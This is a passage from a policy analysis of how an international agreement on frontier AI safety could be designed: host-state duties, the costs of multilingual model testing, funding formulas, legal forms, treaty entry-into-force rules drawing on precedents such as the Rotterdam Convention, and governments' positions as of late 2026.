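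> Within 18 months of joining, a party without a frontier developer shall adopt a law that allows its government to apply the duties of a host state by decree. It shall notify the other parties within 30 days of learning that a frontier developer has emerged on its territory or plans to move there, and shall apply those duties within 90 days. The other parties shall help it prepare if it asks.

The first paragraph would take a legal drafter in most states a few weeks to implement, especially if the secretariat supplied a model law. Some states will still object to doing even that much work on companies they are unlikely ever to have. A few others will object because they hope to attract AI companies with light regulation, and their acceptance matters most.

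### What a review and a test would cost

Tavora, an invented island state, has 300,000 people and no AI institute. It agrees to review one host state's report and to test three popular models in its own language. In this example, an official costs $60,000 a year, or about $270 per working day, and local translators and assessors earn $25 an hour.

For the review, one official spends ten days reading the report and the developers' frameworks and writing questions, then three days on the answers. Two people then attend the meeting, which takes each seven days including travel.

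For the test, a researcher collects 400 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and a translator puts them into Tavoran. The team sends each request to each model in both languages, which produces 2,400 answers. Two people each spend three minutes marking every answer, which takes 240 hours in total. Translating and checking the requests takes another 200 hours.

| Item | Reviewing one report | Testing three models |
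|---|---|---|
| Officials or researchers | 27 working days: $7,400 | Three months: $15,000 |
| Outside adviser | None | Ten days: $10,000 |
| Translation and marking | None | 440 hours: $11,000 |
| Travel for two | $10,000 | None |
| Use of the models | None | $500 |
| Total | $17,400 | $36,500 |

These prices are assumptions, and a real project would probably run over budget. Still, the total of about $54,000 is less than the yearly cost of one official. The test would also be large enough to be useful. If a model refused 95% of the requests in English and 85% in Tavoran, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points. With only 100 requests, the margin would be 8 points, and the developer could reasonably say the gap might be mostly chance.

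Testers need permission as well as money, because developers generally forbid users to send harmful requests and may suspend an account that sends hundreds of them. The host state would have to make its developers give recognised testers accounts that are exempt from suspension, keep the model unchanged during the test and reply to the findings by a fixed date. Developers could do all of this without giving testers access to the model's weights.

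Tavora could not run every kind of test this cheaply. Testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon takes specialists and secure facilities, and the results may be dangerous to publish. For these tests, it makes more sense for states to pool evaluators. If twenty states each paid $150,000 a year, the $3 million total would cover twelve evaluators at $200,000 each and leave $600,000 for security, computing and travel.

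Shared computing would help with testing models that anyone can download, because testers have to run those themselves, but it would make almost no difference for models that run on the developer's own servers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs at least 25 H100 chips to fit in memory, and in practice 32, since the chips usually come in servers of eight. At $3 per chip per hour, a week's use costs about $16,000. A regional pool of the kind proposed in Bridgetown could easily provide this.

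### Who might pay

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund so that governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money can take part in meetings such as the Global Dialogue. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fund, which uses voluntary contributions to pay for experts from developing countries to travel to the panel's meetings. In 2017 the United States, until then the largest contributor, paid nothing, and other governments made up part of the difference. Guterres has proposed a separate Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would cover much more than participation.

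A fixed formula would be a more reliable way to fund testers. The International Maritime Organization bases its members' contributions mainly on the tonnage of their merchant fleets, so the countries with the biggest ship registers pay the most. An AI agreement could charge host states according to their developers' revenue, and each government could decide whether to recover the money from the companies. Direct payments from developers to testers would be simpler, but a tester who needed a developer's grant next year might hesitate to publish a bad result about that developer.

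Governments can also help each other without a fund. The United Kingdom and Norway agreed in November to work more closely on computing power, AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such arrangements are quick to set up, but they tend to connect rich countries that each have something to offer, and Tavora might wait a long time for an invitation. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest a more open arrangement, in which a small group of countries would jointly test how their different AI rules work together and share the results with everyone. Financial regulators already test new products across borders in this way.

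### All UN members or only the host states?

A smaller agreement among the six host states would have advantages. Their officials could discuss how developers protect model weights, or how a model evaded its safeguards, without telling 187 other governments. They could revise a technical annex in weeks. They would bargain only over duties they all had to carry out, and would not have to trade testing rules against development funding. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated common export rules privately and published them within four years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group that grew out of those talks now has 48 members. Developing countries have long complained that it operates as a cartel, but a universal negotiation might not have produced any export rules.

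An AI agreement limited to states with frontier developers would leave out the states that could detect an incident first, refuse to buy a model or host a developer that wants to relocate. It might also amount to an agreement between the United States and China.

The best argument for universal membership is that the harm can reach any country, and people accept rules more readily if they helped make them. Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to comment on the rules that affect them. Universal membership would also leave developers no country outside the agreement to move to, though this matters less for most countries because few have the chips, electricity and skilled staff that a frontier developer needs. The agreement could manage without Tavora's promise to regulate developers, but the lack of such a promise from a country with large data centres and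 cheap power would be a serious gap.

The drafter can get most of both by opening the agreement to every state and protecting the host states in the voting rules. Changing the host-state duty could require a majority of all parties, including at least four of the six host states. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar rule. If its parties cannot reach consensus on tightening the limits on a chemical, the decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Under such a rule, the other 187 states could propose stricter duties but could not impose them without host-state support, and the six host states could not weaken the duties by themselves.

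The agreement would work less well if the United States and China stayed out, because the four remaining host states would answer for only six of the twenty Seoul signatories. Its members could still refuse to buy from developers without a framework, monitor the data centres that those developers rent abroad and publish the results of their own tests. States without frontier developers would then do most of this.

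## Choosing the legal form and the terms of entry into force

Whether the United States and China stay out will depend partly on what other states ask them to join. A General Assembly resolution is enough to recognise the companies' pledges. State reporting can also begin under a resolution, but only a treaty can make it compulsory. A host-state duty needs a treaty from the start. Negotiators could also test a text at the Global Dialogue, or split a treaty into a general convention and later protocols. The times in the table are rough estimates based on earlier negotiations.

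| Form | Speed | Force | Who can block it | How to update it | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Months | Recommendation | A majority of the states voting | A new resolution, usually in the autumn | Recognition, a register, voluntary reporting |
| Outcome of the Global Dialogue | May 2027 | Weaker than a resolution | Any sizeable group of governments | At the next session, if there is one | Testing wording |
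| Framework convention with protocols | Three to five years, then more for each protocol | Binds states that join, part by part | Each state can stay out of any part | New protocols, and annexes that change by vote | Compulsory reporting, then a host-state duty |
| Full treaty | Five to fifteen years | Binds states that join | Each state can stay out; any state can stop talks that need consensus | Amendments that each state must ratify, unless the text has a shortcut | Host-state duty |

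### Resolutions and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly can adopt a resolution quickly because its committees vote on drafts every autumn and the full Assembly usually takes them up in December. Opponents can block a resolution only by winning the vote, and on AI the United States has sometimes been almost alone in opposition. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which passed 117 to 2, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

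A more recent vote was much closer. On 25 November 2026 the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The mild draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI and addressed support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. But Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

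Abstentions do not count, so the draft passed with 58% of the votes cast, although only 41% of UN members voted for it. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that it goes to the full Assembly in December. A resolution on safety frameworks could pass just as narrowly if all its sponsors came from one political camp. It would do better with sponsors from several regions, ideally including a host state such as Canada or South Korea.

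A resolution can also start a reporting system. In 1991 the Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major weapons. More than 120 states reported in some years of the early 2000s, but many later stopped. This might be less of a problem for an AI register because only six host states would need to keep reporting, though the absence of a major one would matter more.

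The Global Dialogue could produce wording by May 2027, but with less force. Governments are supposed to agree on its "common understandings", so a group of them can easily keep a sentence out. Attendance may also be uneven. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries have no secured funding to take part meaningfully in the second session. The Dialogue is most useful for finding out which sentences governments can accept, so that the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact can move them into a resolution.

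### Conventions, protocols and treaties

A framework convention sets out general aims, institutions and light duties. More demanding duties go into protocols, which are separate treaties that members can join later. The ozone treaties are the best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than research and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on specific chemicals, and it entered into force in 1989. For AI, the convention could contain state reporting, incident notification and help for testers, and a protocol could add the host-state duty.

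This division would also make it easier for a US president to join. A treaty normally needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, which is very hard to get. But presidents sometimes join an agreement without asking the Senate when existing law allows them to carry it out, as Barack Obama did with the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013. A reporting convention might qualify, but a protocol that required a new federal law on safety frameworks almost certainly would not. The disadvantage is that a later president could leave just as easily.

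Framework conventions have a poor record when the important states have no intention of joining the protocol. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, but the first protocol with emission limits took effect only in 2005, without the United States. A full treaty avoids this by putting every duty in one text, so a state cannot accept the light duties and ignore the rest. It is also the form governments are least likely to agree on. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, said in July 2026 that genuinely binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

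The rules of a negotiation can matter as much as its subject. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under a convention that works by consensus. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 42 states there said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, while others thought existing law was enough. Supporters of a new instrument could move to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions. Governments wrote those two treaties quickly, but the largest military powers never joined them.

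Drafters could keep a compute threshold up to date through tacit acceptance, a fast amendment method used in shipping safety law. Technical changes to the main shipping safety convention take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If drafters replaced tonnage with computing capacity, the United States could block every change alone. A fairer rule would let a change take effect after six months unless three of the six host states object.

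An annex can also refer to technical standards, which experts can revise without a diplomatic conference. The ITU adopted one for benchmarking foundation models (large general-purpose models) in March 2025. But Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the work to implement it, and the US government may not trust tests that a Chinese institute helped to design. The annex should therefore name a specific version of each standard, and the parties should vote before a new version replaces it.

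### From voluntary to binding: trade in hazardous chemicals

In the 1980s, companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned. Many importing countries did not know about the bans and had no laboratories to test the products. They asked for a rule of prior informed consent, under which an exporter could ship a banned or severely restricted chemical only after the importing government had learned of the risks and agreed. Exporting countries objected, and governments left the rule out of the code of conduct on pesticides that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted in 1985. In 1989, governments accepted it as a voluntary procedure.

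FAO and the UN Environment Programme ran the procedure. A government that banned a chemical for health or environmental reasons notified them. Experts then summarised the dangers in a short document for all participating countries. Each country replied that it would accept imports, refuse them or accept them with conditions, and the two organisations circulated the answers. Exporting governments were asked to make sure that their companies respected these answers, but a company that shipped the chemical anyway did not put its government in breach of any treaty. By 1998 more than 150 countries were taking part.

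Importing countries wanted the procedure to be binding, and by the mid-1990s several exporters had reasons to agree. The European Community had made it compulsory for its own companies in 1992, so those companies would benefit if their competitors had to follow it too. Pesticide manufacturers preferred a common procedure to a ban on exporting products that were illegal at home, which the US Congress had debated around 1990. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio set a target of full participation by 2000, possibly through binding rules. The procedure also already worked, and governments had contact points and several years of experience with it, so they were mostly turning a familiar routine into law.

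Formal negotiations began in March 1996 and took two years. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. It makes exporting states responsible for ensuring that their companies respect importers' decisions, much as a host state would be responsible for its developers. The convention needed 50 ratifications to enter into force, which took another five years, and it took effect on 24 February 2004. In the meantime, governments applied the new procedure voluntarily, which let them keep reviewing chemicals. At their first meeting, the parties added 14 chemicals to the original list of 27.

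The convention has been less successful at adding commercially important chemicals to its list, because each addition requires consensus. Its scientific committee found that chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, met the criteria, but a handful of countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, blocked its listing at every regular meeting from 2006 to 2025. Listing would require exporters to get informed consent but would not ban the substance. If an AI treaty required consensus to change its thresholds, a single country that hosts an affected developer could block the change.

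The chemicals case is a stronger argument for making state reporting binding than for a host-state duty. Like importers of chemicals, states without frontier developers want reliable information about products made elsewhere and the right to refuse them. But the voluntary chemicals procedure was already for governments, whereas the Seoul commitments were made by companies, so states would first have to agree on a voluntary procedure of their own. The resolution suggested earlier, with its register, could provide one.

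The Rotterdam Convention also required less of exporting states. They had to respect another country's refusal to import a chemical, but did not have to supervise how factories developed their products. Customs officials can stop a shipment of chemicals, whereas users can reach an AI model over the internet. And because many countries export chemicals, the convention was useful without the United States, which signed but never ratified it. An AI treaty without the United States would not cover eleven of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

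If AI followed the same timetable, starting from the Seoul commitments instead of the 1989 procedure, states would adopt a treaty in 2033 and it would take effect in 2039, which is far too slow. But formal negotiation took only two of the fifteen years. States could shorten the rest by setting a date for treaty talks when they create the voluntary procedure, and by applying the treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications.

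### When the treaty takes effect

A treaty's final clauses set how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it binds anybody. If the requirement is too low, the treaty can take effect without the states that matter most, and if it is too high, one government can block the treaty forever.

The UN panel's estimates of national shares of supercomputing power can serve as a rough proxy for each country's weight in AI. The United States has about 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The other countries can therefore reach at most 25% without the United States and 85% without China. The table shows which rules the parties could satisfy if the United States, China or both stayed out.

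| Rule | Without the United States | Without China | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ratifications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 ratifications and at least 10% of capacity | Yes | Yes | Only if every other country with capacity joins |
| 60 ratifications and at least 20% | Only with China and half of the rest | Yes | No |
| 60 ratifications and more than 25% | No | Yes | No |
| 60 ratifications and more than 85% | No | No | No |
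| Ratification by all six host states | No | No | No |

An AI treaty that required 60 ratifications, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea did, could enter into force without a single host state, because the 187 other UN members could supply three times that number. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications and took effect in 2021, although no country with nuclear weapons had joined. Its supporters hope to stigmatise the weapons and may have some success, but the treaty has not obliged any government to give one up. An AI treaty that no host state had joined could still organise the work suggested earlier for states without frontier developers, but its duties on host states would not bind any government.

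Adding a required share of computing capacity solves this problem but creates a veto. The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had about 36%, decided in 2001 not to ratify, so the others could reach 55% only with Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. In AI, the United States has such a large share of computing capacity that a 55% rule would require it to join, and its share alone would then satisfy the percentage.

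The percentages are also unreliable, since owners do not have to disclose their machines. A rule based on current capacity would cause arguments about who counts it, and about whether an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi belongs in the total for the United States or the Emirates. Drafters could avoid most of these arguments by printing a table of shares in an annex when they adopt the treaty, as Kyoto's negotiators did with 1990 emissions.

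The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the strictest kind of entry-into-force rule. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but thirty years later it is still not in force because nine of the 44 are not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

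India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, partly because India was on the list of states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but India can still stop the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. A list of six AI host states would be shorter, but it would allow the United Arab Emirates, which hosts two developers, to hold up rules for all the others.

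The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, but the preparatory organisation that states set up for it in Vienna already runs around 300 monitoring stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI treaty may also take a long time to enter into force, and a secretariat could collect reports and train evaluators in the meantime.

A drafter does not have to choose one threshold for the whole treaty. Reporting works reasonably well with only some of the host states, while compulsory testing before release would have to be reciprocal. The illustrative clause below therefore treats them separately:

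> This agreement enters into force 90 days after 30 states, including at least two host states, have ratified it. The article on testing before release applies only when parties holding more than 85% of the computing capacity listed in the annex have accepted it. A state may declare on signing that it will apply the articles on reporting and incidents provisionally.

Canada and France could satisfy the host-state requirement in the first paragraph. The second paragraph would need both the United States and China, which together have 90%. Either country could therefore block the testing article, but doing so would not stop the others from reporting.

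### Positions in December 2026

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop his risk management framework "within the next year", "backed by independent and credible oversight" (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In a more cautious passage from the same day, quoted by allAfrica, he asked states only to "begin discussions". The difference matters to a drafter because, under the second wording, governments could begin discussions in May 2027 and say they had done what he asked.

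Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua reports. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted companies to be held accountable, as happens in aviation and medicine. In the same speech he called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on frontier AI. His proposal therefore fits a resolution with reporting better than it fits a host-state duty. His successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke in Bridgetown, may have other priorities.

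The United States has consistently opposed UN rules for AI, in increasingly strong language. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in November 2025, which passed the committee by 166 votes to 5. The United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

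The United States has accepted commitments outside the UN. It signed the voluntary White House Accord with its own companies that month. In June, according to Tanner and colleagues, it had issued a joint statement with 34 other countries on AI opportunity, which promotes growth rather than restrictions. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that it agreed with China in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. It apparently objects more to UN authority than to cooperation in general. A UN treaty with a host-state duty looks unattainable while this policy lasts, and the United States would probably vote against recognition as well. It might agree to share incident reports with a few governments, or pass its own law on frameworks for domestic reasons.

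China sounds much more supportive. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 24 November that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing technology worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). A longer Chinese report on Xinhua's website adds that he wanted governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus and said AI must always remain under human control. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

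These statements leave all three options open, but they promise very little. Fu did not say that foreign governments could question China about DeepSeek, or that an independent body could test its models. A demand for broad consensus can also become a veto. As long as the United States refuses to negotiate, China can support UN governance without showing which duties it would accept. Fu's complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security and build technological barriers suggests that China might want looser controls on chip exports in return. China is also building an alternative. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which is to be based in Shanghai.

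Some company leaders are now asking for more than their governments will offer. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council on 23 September that the risks call for global action by governments rather than self-regulation. AFP notes that others, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, want to move at full speed. Companies cannot ratify a treaty, and drafters cannot tell from a general call for rules which inspections or penalties the companies would support. The quickest way for companies to show they are serious would be to file with a UN register and lobby their own legislatures for a law on frameworks.

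The table summarises what each position leaves open. The entries are judgements based on public statements, and any position could change in a real negotiation.

| Position | Recognition | State reporting | Host-state duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Compatible with his call | Closest to it, especially on incidents | Goes further than he has asked |
| United States | Likely to vote no, but cannot block it | Possible in a small group outside the UN | Only through its own legislation |
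| China | Open | Open in principle, details untested | Unclear |
| Altman and Amodei | Open | Open | Open in principle, details missing |

Recognition and voluntary reporting could therefore go ahead through a General Assembly resolution in the autumn of 2027. The same resolution could set a date for negotiating a framework convention and leave the host-state duty to a protocol. The United States would probably not take part at first. But if its new channel with China produced a standard incident-reporting form, the convention could copy it, and either government would then find it harder to argue that the form's questions were unreasonable.
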